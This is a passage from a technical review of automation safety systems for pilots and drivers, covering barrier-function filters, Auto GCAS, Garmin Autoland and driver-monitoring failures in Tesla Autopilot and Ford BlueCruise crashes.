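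A one-variable example shows how this barrier handles a fault. Suppose the deviation follows d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + *y*<sub>a</sub>, so it decays without assistance, and the filter has to keep it between −2 and 2. With *b*₃ = 4 − *e*² and a γ of 10, the highest permitted command is 16 at a deviation of 1, 2.9 at 1.9, and 2 at the limit of 2. A command stuck at 6 passes unchanged until the deviation is about 1.6. The filter then reduces it towards 2, which is just enough to hold the deviation at its limit, so part of the fault always gets through.

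Uzun and Yildiz can calculate *M*, the largest possible mismatch between how the actual and baseline workloads evolve within the permitted deviation, and they use it to set the gap between the two workload limits. If *M* stays constant, the gap is 2*M*/γ, so a smaller permitted deviation also brings the limits closer together.

This spacing completes the proof. With the assistant off, the upper workload barrier satisfies

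d*b*₂/d*t* + γ*b*₂ = *M* − Δ

where Δ is the actual mismatch. Since Δ can never exceed *M*, the result is never negative, and the barrier condition holds. The same argument works for the lower limit, and the choice of *W* takes care of the deviation. Zero assistance is therefore always a permitted command, the filter always has an answer, and none of the three barriers can become negative.

### What the simulated F-16 gained and lost

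Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter on equations for an F-16 fighter close to level flight. The target pitch angle swung by up to about ten degrees in each direction. The pilot model flew alone for ten seconds before the assistant and the filter came on. The assistant was a copy of the pilot model, so when it worked properly it added a second, identical reaction to the same error.

In the four faulty cases, the assistant's command drifted steadily away from zero, froze at 0.6 radians, had the wrong sign, or was 35 times too strong. The table gives the change in tracking error from the pilot-alone value of 0.0613 radians, or about 3.5 degrees. Errors are root-mean-square, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

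| Assistance | Error without filter | Error with filter | Peak workload difference without / with filter | Time filter changed the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% | 0.050 / 0.023 | 57.7% |
| Drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% | 0.139 / 0.019 | 100% |
| Frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% | 0.085 / 0.016 | 100% |
| Wrong sign | +61.9% | +11.1% | 0.176 / 0.025 | 67.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% | 2.434 / 0.023 | 97.2% |

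The filter greatly improved every faulty case. With it, the drifting and frozen assistants had almost no effect on tracking. When the assistant's command had the wrong sign, the pilot still did 11.1% worse than alone, because the filter limits how far the assistant can push the aircraft but does not check whether the push helps. This also explains the odd result in the last row, where a grossly excessive command became slightly more useful than filtered good assistance. The command pointed the right way, so once the filter had reduced it, it acted as strong assistance.

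As the first row shows, good assistance reduced the error by 30.2% without the filter but by only 12.9% with it, so the pilot lost 57% of the improvement. The filter changed the assistant's command more than half of the time, although nothing was wrong.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the assistant fails. The filter lowers average tracking error overall only if the assistant is faulty at least 16% of the time with the most violent fault, 25% with the wrong-sign fault and 68% with the frozen fault. No one would certify an assistant that failed so often. The argument for the filter therefore has to be its effect on the worst moments, such as the peak workload difference, which it reduced from 2.434 to 0.023 with the strongest fault.

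A larger permitted deviation would preserve more of the benefit but let through more of each fault. Uzun and Yildiz report results only for η = 0.08, where the deviation barrier was the one that restricted the assistant most of the time. Results for several values would let a designer make an informed trade-off. They also compared the new filter with their 2025 method when the assistant drifted. The 2025 method's limits moved with the fault and let the growing command through, while the new filter's limits did not move.

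### What has to be true of the pilot and the aircraft

No human took part in the simulation, so it does not test the theorem's least certain premise, that the pilot behaves as the equation describes. The model pilot reacts with the same strength and delay throughout the flight. A real pilot may pull harder when startled, respond late when tired, or stop tracking the target to answer the radio.

A guarantee can survive small errors in a model. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a system with disturbances can still stay inside a set somewhat larger than the original. If the car in the example moves up to 0.5 m/s faster than its speedometer shows, it may end up one metre from the wall instead of two. To use this result, designers need a limit on the size of the disturbance, and Uzun and Yildiz's proof doesn't include one for pilots who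 differ from the model.

The filter also needs the aircraft's true state as input. All four simulated faults affect the assistant's output, and none affects the sensors. A false sensor reading like the one that triggered MCAS would reach the filter as well, and the filter might then intervene based on a state the aircraft isn't in.

Another condition is that the software has information on the target pitch angle and how it is changing. A laboratory task shows the target on the screen, but in an aircraft often only the pilot knows it. If a pilot on approach sees a vehicle on the runway and pulls up, the simulated pilot continues the approach because nobody has entered the new plan into the software. The real aircraft then departs from the baseline even if the assistant does nothing. Switching the assistant off would not bring the aircraft back within the limits, so the theorem no longer applies.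 The Delft experiment and CODA's design had a similar problem with controllers' plans.

The proof also requires the pilot and aircraft to be stable without the assistant, meaning that any disturbance dies away. Uzun and Yildiz justify this by considering a "well-trained pilot". This requirement excludes a pilot whose late corrections make the aircraft's swings grow. The simulated F-16 also has a separate feedback controller that helps keep it stable and is never switched off. "Pilot alone" therefore means a pilot with a working flight-control computer, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply if that computer fails.

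The proof requires zero assistance to be a permitted command, so switching off the assistant must be acceptable at every moment. This is the mathematical form of the fallback assumption that the pilot can fly without help. The assumption is reasonable when the assistant only improves a capable pilot's tracking, but it fails when the pilot is incapacitated.

Finally, the theorem assumes continuous time, but a computer updates its commands in steps. If the software in the car example checked the distance only once every three seconds, it could allow 8 m/s at 18 metres, and the car would hit the wall before the next check. Flight computers update far more often, but engineers still have to verify that the update rate is high enough.

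### What the theorem does not bound

Even if every condition holds, the theorem limits only the pilot's workload and the deviation from the baseline. It sets no minimum altitude or minimum distance from other aircraft. If the target leads into a mountain, the simulated pilot flies into it, and the filter keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated path.

The filter can also block a manoeuvre that would save the aircraft. An automatic pull-up to avoid the ground departs from the baseline as sharply as a serious fault does, so the filter would restrict it in the same way. Designers could give such manoeuvres priority over the filter, but then the filter would not restrict a false pull-up either.

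The workload limits are a more basic problem for adaptive automation. They keep the pilot's workload close to what it would be without help, so if the pilot alone would be overloaded, the filter restricts the relief an adaptive assistant is supposed to provide. The lower limit makes sense during routine flight, but much less when the pilot already has too much to do. A designer could instead base the upper limit on what pilots can safely handle, but the proof depends on the unassisted baseline, so it would no longer guarantee that switching the assistant off is always permitted.

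Adding a barrier for altitude would raise the same difficulty. If the aircraft is already descending towards high ground, doing nothing may violate the barrier, so the filter would need a different fallback, such as a climb. The proof would then have to show that the aircraft can always climb steeply enough.

A filter can also satisfy its barriers and still control the system badly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how such filters can bring a system to rest in the wrong place, make it oscillate indefinitely or let it drift away without limit. A robot that has to reach the far side of an obstacle may stop in front of it forever, staying safe but never completing its task. An aircraft can't stop, so endless oscillation would be a bigger concern.

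### Barriers around the hazard itself

Other researchers apply the barrier to physical danger instead of the operator's workload. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for racing cars that 83 people tried in a simulator. A neural network learned which combinations of situation and command lead to danger, so the designers needed no equations for the car and no model of the driver. The filter intervenes early and smoothly instead of taking over at the last moment, and the paper reports a significant gain in safety without a loss of the driver's agency. This guarantee is also conditional, since it holds only if the network has learned a valid barrier.

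Barriers and assistance can also work against each other. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people controlled a robot remotely with different kinds of help. Among the modes in which software shared the steering, the one with a barrier had the fewest collisions, but operators had even fewer with the barrier alone. One group of participants preferred no assistance, and another preferred shared steering with the barrier. The modes in between got mixed ratings, and participants felt less in control when the help differed from what they intended.

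### Guarantees that include a model of the person

When the outcome depends on how a person responds, the proof must assume some limit on what that person might do. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a range of choices. At one end, designers allow for every physically possible action, which makes the guarantee strong but the automation very cautious. A car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could hardly join a motorway. At the other end, designers exclude reckless behaviour, which makes the automation more useful but means the guarantee covers fewer people.

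Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) took a middle position in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*. They let the human driver do anything when safety is not at stake, but assume that the driver will brake at least at a certain rate when necessary to avoid a collision. Before each action, the robot car calculates every position the two cars could reach if it then braked and the driver braked at least that hard. If all these positions are safe until both cars have stopped, it takes the action. Otherwise it brakes immediately.

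With simulated drivers, a robot using this check never collided in 100 runs of each task, and it reached its goal much faster than a more cautious alternative. When 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard, the robot was still faster than the alternative but somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues had set the assumed braking as aggressively as the simulated drivers allowed, and they had encouraged participants to reach their goal first but to put safety above everything else. They suggest using more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

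The test did not contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only to people who behave as assumed. Inala and colleagues call the property "safe modulo fault", where a fault is any human behaviour outside the model, regardless of who is to blame for the crash. Limiting the guarantee in this way is logically sound, but it can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. A manufacturer would also have to report how often people behave in ways the model does not cover.

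*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) used an algorithm to learn a driver's behaviour from a simulation instead of specifying it by hand. The simulation was based on ACT-R, a psychological model that imitates perception, memory and decisions in steps of 50 milliseconds. The simulated driver followed another car and chose how hard to accelerate or brake. The algorithm presented the driver with sequences drawn from four distance levels, recorded the reactions and condensed them into a machine with 13 states. Each state has one reaction to each distance level, giving 52 transitions.

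A computer can search a model this small exhaustively. Hajnorouzi and colleagues treated driving as a game in which the automation tries to stay safe against every move open to the driver model and the traffic. The software found a winning strategy with three modes. The automation leaves the driver alone when the distance is comfortable, gives a hint when the risk rises, and brakes when a collision is close. When the simulated driver accelerated at a bad moment, for instance, the automation braked instead.

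The strategy is correct for the 13-state machine, which simplifies ACT-R, itself a simplified model of a driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose to test each strategy against the full psychological model and refine the small machine whenever the test fails, but they had not yet done this, and no real drivers took part. The safety property requires only that the following car's position stay behind the leading car's. If both positions refer to the front bumpers, the cars could overlap by several metres without violating it.

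In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) account for uncertainty about the driver by using software that calculates a set of possible values for the driver's trust, perceived risk and workload, instead of a single value. Automation that is safe for every value in the set would be safe for the driver, provided the set contains the true value.

The data came from 20 people in a driving simulator. The car could drive itself, and the participants could take over or hand back control at any time. At some intersections they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. For each person, the software fitted a simple model to the earlier part of the drive and chose the smallest error margins that contained all the ratings so far. Between ratings, it narrowed the set of possible values according to whether the driver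 was using the automation.

The sets contain the driver's state by construction during the earlier part of the drive. Jeevanandam and Jain write that the sets would still do so later only if that part had shown every kind of behaviour typical of the driver, a condition they call "unrealistic". They excluded five participants, including two who crashed. Of the 14 participants with listed results, four gave later ratings that always agreed with the estimated set, and two gave ratings that agreed only half the time. When the software detected a contradiction, it refitted the model at the next rating.

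Larger sets are more likely to be correct. For one driver with perfect agreement, the sets covered 0.4% of the possible values on average, which would be precise enough to act on. For another, they covered 38%, and an automation that had to be safe for all of those values would need to be almost as cautious as one with no information about the driver. Jeevanandam and Jain have not yet connected the estimates to an automation that acts on them. In their experiment, the self-driving function handled the entire route without an error, so trusting it completely was never a mistake.

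## Systems that take control when the pilot does not respond

TCAS, MCAS and Uzun and Yildiz's filter all leave the pilot as the last safeguard, so each can fail if the pilot does not act as its designers assumed. Two systems now in service instead act as a fallback for the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, and Garmin's emergency Autoland lands a small aircraft whose pilot has stopped responding.

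### How Auto GCAS works

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or faint from a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Older systems only warned the pilot. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011) argued that any further large reduction in accidents would require systems that also take control of the aircraft.

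While the pilot flies, Auto GCAS keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. According to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), the software predicts a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It then takes the ground heights around the flight path from a digital map and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a simple profile of the terrain ahead. When the predicted path touches this profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery, as *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) explains. The pilot then gets control back.

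The pilot can end a recovery at any time or switch the whole system off. This protects against a false pull-up, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct one. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can start a recovery themselves, so the aircraft has adaptable as well as adaptive automation.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collisions comes last because an unnecessary pull-up can ruin a mission, and pilots who expect such pull-ups will switch the system off and lose its protection.

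### Why the flight path is enough

In 2016 a student pilot fainted during a turn at about 8.3 g, and his F-16 went into a steepening dive with its afterburner on. *Auto-GCAS at work*, a press account reposted on a pilots' forum, describes the seconds before the automatic recovery. The instructor, who was in another aircraft, called for him to recover as the jet passed 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later, when it was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive. He was making a third call when Auto GCAS began the recovery, at around 8,700 feet and 650 knots according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016).

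The software did not need to establish that the student was unconscious, because the same pull-up would have been right for a pilot who was disoriented or looking at the wrong instrument. Waiting also makes the trigger more reliable, because an alert pilot is less likely to still be diving on purpose as the aircraft nears the last possible moment for recovery. The software therefore avoids the difficulties of reading brain signals and linking them to unsafe performance.

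The system relies instead on the assumptions that the map and the aircraft's measured position are accurate, that the aircraft can fly the predicted recovery, and that the recovery path is clear.

### Later activation means fewer nuisances and less margin

A recovery that the pilot did not need is called a nuisance. The 2016 figures show why designers can't eliminate nuisances simply by waiting longer. At 650 knots in a 55-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 900 feet of height every second. If it keeps its speed and pulls *n* times the force of gravity, the height it loses while levelling out is

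*h* = (*v*² / *g*) ln[(*n* − cos θ) / (*n* − 1)]

where *v* is the speed, θ the dive angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 g this gives about 3,800 feet. If rolling upright and building up the pull take one second, which costs another 900 feet, the last possible moment to begin is 4,700 feet above level ground.

The table shows what happens if the software begins a little earlier than that. In the third column, the map puts the ground 300 feet too low and the recovery begins half a second late, which together bring the aircraft 750 feet closer to the ground. The last column gives invented figures for how many times in 1,000 deliberate dives the software would interrupt a pilot who was about to pull up anyway.

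| Time to spare at activation | Planned clearance | Clearance with both errors | Nuisances per 1,000 dives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2,700 ft | 1,950 ft | 200 |
| 2 s | 1,800 ft | 1,050 ft | 40 |
| 1 s | 900 ft | 150 ft | 5 |
| 0.5 s | 450 ft | hits the ground | 1 |

To help find an acceptable compromise, test pilots flew towards terrain, began their own recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. Lyons and colleagues define the "nuisance budget" as the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it still works. All the errors in the map, the position and the autopilot have to fit within this time. The acceptable time was the same for all aircraft, but the acceptable height depends on speed and dive angle.

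A stronger pull-up makes both aims easier to meet. At 2 g, the pull-out in the example would take about 13,300 feet, so the software would have to act more than ten seconds earlier, when many alert pilots would still be diving on purpose. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which applies the mathematics of safety filters to this problem, notes that pilots may also see a gentle intervention as unnecessary because they could have flown it themselves.

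### Tests, saves and crashes

By 2009, engineers had worked on the system in an experimental F-16 for 22 years. It had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries, and over 40 pilots had evaluated it. Skoog reports that it saved the test aircraft in 1995. A later campaign prepared the system for ordinary F-16s. Crews built up to the dangerous runs gradually, starting with at least four seconds to spare and never going below 1.5 seconds. The campaign took 103 test flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, over an area that included Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The crew tested whether the aircraft could fly at low level without nuisance activations, and flew it through the kinds of dive that typically end in F-16 crashes.

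The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in autumn 2014 and extended it to the F-35 in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier projection was nine pilots and 11 F-16s saved over the rest of the F-16's service life. The laboratory's count is more convincing than most estimates of prevented accidents, because the system acts only when the pilot has very little time left to recover unaided.

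The laboratory also writes that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it isn't a success rate measured in service. To calculate that rate, the Air Force would have to compare the number of saves with the number of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway, but the laboratory's count covers only the saves.

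An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) cannot prevent some crashes. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the FAA, give the example of an interlock that disables the system when the landing gear is down. The interlock stops the software from trying to prevent every landing, but it also leaves a pilot who becomes disoriented on final approach without protection. The system can also begin a recovery and fail to clear the terrain, for instance because the map is wrong.

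In 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in the crash of an F-16 that did not have Auto GCAS. The commander of George's old squadron, quoted by the Air Force Reserve Command, believes an automatic pull-up could have saved them. The Air Force first introduced Auto GCAS on newer F-16s, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that engineers were still looking for a solution for the older ones.

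The system could also change how pilots fly. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they would otherwise dare. The system was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it.

### Bringing Auto GCAS to light aircraft

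LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify a similar system for small private aircraft. They distinguish nuisances, in which the system works as designed, from erroneous activations, which happen because of a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. An erroneous activation can create a danger where there was none. Citing the 737 MAX, they write that designers must show more than that the system prevents collisions. They compare the risk with and without it:

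risk ratio = (*N* + *U* + *I*) / *C*

Here *C* is the number of collisions without the system, *N* the number it was not designed to prevent, *U* the number it tries and fails to prevent, and *I* the number it causes. Suppose a fleet would have 20 collisions without the system. If the system was not designed to prevent two of them, tries and fails to prevent one more, and causes one through a false activation, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. The system saves many lives overall, but the people in the aircraft with the false activation would have been safer without it.

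LeClair and colleagues propose limiting erroneous activations that create a risk of collision to one per 100,000 flight hours en route and one per 10,000 near airports. These limits are generous, since American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2019, and a system at the en-route limit could create a new danger about as often as fatal accidents already happen. The limits are acceptable only if pilots stop nearly all of these activations in time, and Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS. LeClair and colleagues consider correct intervention likely in clear daylight, but in cloud the pilot first has to check other instruments, so they require dedicated alerts and emergency procedures.

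They also tested an experimental version on a light aircraft for 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisances, but the tests also exposed critical software deficiencies. For cruising flight over mountains, they aim for no more than one nuisance in 1,000 hours. Even 61.3 hours without a nuisance would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 20 hours.

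### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, which doesn't help if the pilot stays unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020, takes over for the rest of the flight. The pilot or a passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the aircraft has been flying erratically, if cabin pressure is lost, or if the pilot has not touched the controls for a long time. In the last case, the system first prompts the pilot to press a key.

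This trigger does measure the operator, but only whether they respond, and the pilot can usually dismiss a false alarm with one key press. Autoland has time to check for a response because an aircraft in cruise is not about to hit anything. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, pilots have two minutes to cancel an automatic activation and can still disconnect the system at any time after that.

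Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or closer if fuel is short. Its choice depends on weather, wind and runway length, and it usually avoids the busiest airports. It sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call, followed by its destination, runway and expected landing time. It then flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

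Autoland relies much more on cleared airspace than a short pull-up does. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that Autoland cannot detect other traffic and does not follow controllers' instructions. After the first call, it flies straight for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. At 250 knots, it covers less than two nautical miles in that time. It may land against the flow of traffic, and the British notice adds that it will not abandon the landing even if the runway is blocked. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns.

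Sources disagree about whether an aircraft under Autoland follows TCAS commands. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper by the international controllers' federation, says it can comply. The FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority both say it doesn't, and they are the better sources because they are regulators that have approved or reviewed the system. The crew of the other aircraft may therefore have to avoid a collision on their own.

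### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

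The radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated. In a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator said the pilots had chosen to leave the system on and monitor it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning the crew could not take back some tasks and leave the rest to the system. This is the operator's account, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported at the time that the NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate.

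The system had detected a loss of pressure, but its standard message reported that the pilots were incapacitated. The error was harmless because the tower treated the aircraft as one that could not answer, held other traffic and closed the airport. However, the landing did not test the system in the situation Garmin built it for, because two conscious pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

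It remains the only recorded emergency landing by Autoland. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported only one real-world activation. That count leaves out a September 2024 incident that IFATCA describes. After an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet on approach to Austin, Texas, Autoland activated twice for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft.

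### Why a sector has no pull-up

Autoland replaces the pilot but gives the controller more work. IFATCA notes that the controller must keep other traffic away from an aircraft that chooses its own path. It also notes that there is still no international standard for how such systems should behave. In European simulations of incapacitated crews, one team stopped other use of the runway when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles from landing, while another suggested 50. It is still unsettled who is responsible for separation in the meantime.

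A similar fallback for the controller would be much harder to build. The ground does not move, and an aircraft diving towards it should nearly always climb. A sector with 16 aircraft has 120 pairs to keep apart, and moving one aircraft changes its distance from the other 15, none of which can stop and wait. Suppose two aircraft are converging at 35,000 feet, with a third above them at 36,000 and a fourth below at 34,000. If one of the first two climbs or descends, that may solve their conflict but create another.

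Software can search for instructions that keep all 16 aircraft apart, but it has to produce a new plan for each situation instead of using one well-tested manoeuvre. The plan also depends on the wind, the pilots' response and what neighbouring sectors can accept. Pilots tolerate Auto GCAS because it waits until the last moment, but waiting that long here would leave no time for a good plan. TCAS can wait because it deals with only a few nearby aircraft for less than a minute, and even then someone has to sort out the traffic afterwards.

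If a controller stops responding, the closest practical equivalent to Autoland's button is an alarm that calls another controller. That person would have to be near enough to hear the alarm, unlike the second controller in Zurich, and would need time to understand the traffic.

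## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

Partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2, steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver remains responsible for watching the road, noticing hazards and taking over when the automation fails. If the driver stops responding, the car gives a series of warnings and then slows down as a last step, which is impossible in a sector full of aircraft. The system is adaptable because the driver switches it on, but the monitoring adds an adaptive part because the car warns the driver and eventually brakes automatically.

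Carmakers have tried operator monitoring on far more people than any aviation programme has. One Tesla recall covered two million cars. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of nine other large carmakers, in which 54% of 2023 model-year vehicles could keep themselves centred in a lane. Unlike pilots and controllers, drivers who supervise these systems need only an ordinary driving licence.

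### What the wheel and the camera measure

A torque sensor measures the turning force a driver applies to the steering wheel. Torque doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. A weight hung on the rim can also imitate a hand, and a relaxed hand may apply too little force to register. Before a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, that the NTSB investigated, the automation had been on for 37 minutes, and the sensor had detected torque for only 25 seconds of that time.

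A driver-facing camera tracks the eyes and head, and software works out which part of the car or road the driver is looking at. This gives more direct evidence of attention, and it needs no electrodes, unlike the EEG monitors tested on controllers. But looking at the road doesn't prove that the driver has noticed a hazard or intends to act on it. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard and still waited for the car to respond.

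The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E uses both methods in its BlueCruise system. In hands-on mode, a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without torque on the steering wheel, and the warnings then escalate. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped motorways, the driver needs to apply torque only to start the system, and the camera then monitors the driver.

If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car gives its first warning. This is a message on the instrument panel and a chime, which sound and appear together unless the driver is looking at the panel, in which case the chime follows the message by three seconds. The car then gives a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still does not respond, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Slowing down gives the driver more time, but a slow or stationary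 car in a motorway lane is also a hazard. In both of the BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the Ford hit a stationary car.

### Tempe, 2018: a camera without a warning

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a paid test driver was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB's investigation, completed in 2019, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. When it finally identified an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response for one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to prevent false alarms from triggering emergency manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo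 emergency braking while its own software was driving.

The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. A camera inside the car recorded this clearly enough to reconstruct her inattention afterwards, but no software analysed the images as she drove or used them to warn her. Her managers rarely reviewed such recordings. A second person in the car might have noticed, but Uber had earlier removed that person from its test cars.

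### Tesla Autopilot: hands on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic. Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an investigation after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. By 2022 NHTSA had found that many of the drivers in crashes had their hands on the wheel but did nothing to avoid the collision (Fortune, 2022).

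NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
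|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

A car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA notes that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. They had followed the rule about keeping their hands on the wheel, but the monitor did not detect the inattention that the rule was supposed to prevent. Because the analysis included only crashes, it can't show how many other drivers noticed a hazard in time, but it does show that meeting the criteria did not guarantee that a driver could take over.

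Using the steering wheel to check attention caused a second problem. If the driver turned the wheel too hard, the automatic steering switched off while the cruise control stayed on. The investigators examined 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have done this without meaning to or without noticing, and 43 of these happened within five seconds. A driver therefore had to apply enough force for the monitor to detect, but not enough to switch off the automatic steering. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer for a moment and then resumed automatically. NHTSA described Tesla as an "industry outlier" that combined weak monitoring with automation that drivers could use very freely.

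In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, and updated their software. According to the recall description quoted by Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose the use of automatic steering. The automation available to a driver therefore depends on how they responded to earlier warnings.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and says that preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers most prone to relying too much on the automation are probably the least likely to opt in. The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because a fleet of two million cars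 will have some crashes under any system, and the document doesn't compare crash rates before and after the update.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received Tesla's software remedy by the end of 2025. That figure does not show whether drivers paid more attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress was still urging the regulator to address misuse of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system.

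Even if a monitor measures attention perfectly, the car must also detect its own failures early enough to warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) reviewed Full Self-Driving crashes in which common road conditions had impaired the cameras that observe the road. The software either failed to detect the impairment or warned the driver only immediately before the crash, and it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

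### Ford BlueCruise: eyes on the road

Ford avoided two weaknesses of Autopilot by tracking the driver's gaze and limiting hands-free driving to suitable roads. Even so, two Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars in early 2024, killing three people. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February, the driver was following directions to a charging station. His car hit a Honda standing in the centre lane at about 75 mph. The camera system had recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

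- at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, then at the road for 0.4
- at the screen for 1.6 seconds, then at the road for 0.4
- at the screen for 1.0 second, then at the road for 0.2

The driver had looked at the road for one second in total, but the software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count towards a warning. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and spend 96% of a journey looking away from the road without getting a warning.

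The driver got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away. The NTSB estimates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The system had the data to detect this pattern, but it assessed each look separately. Each warning probably brought his eyes back to the road, which stopped the warning without restoring his attention to the traffic.

The crash in Philadelphia a week later exposed a different gap in driver monitoring. At 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old driver was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. For the last five seconds before the crash, the camera system had classed her with high confidence as looking at the road. A saved image shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the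 steering wheel.

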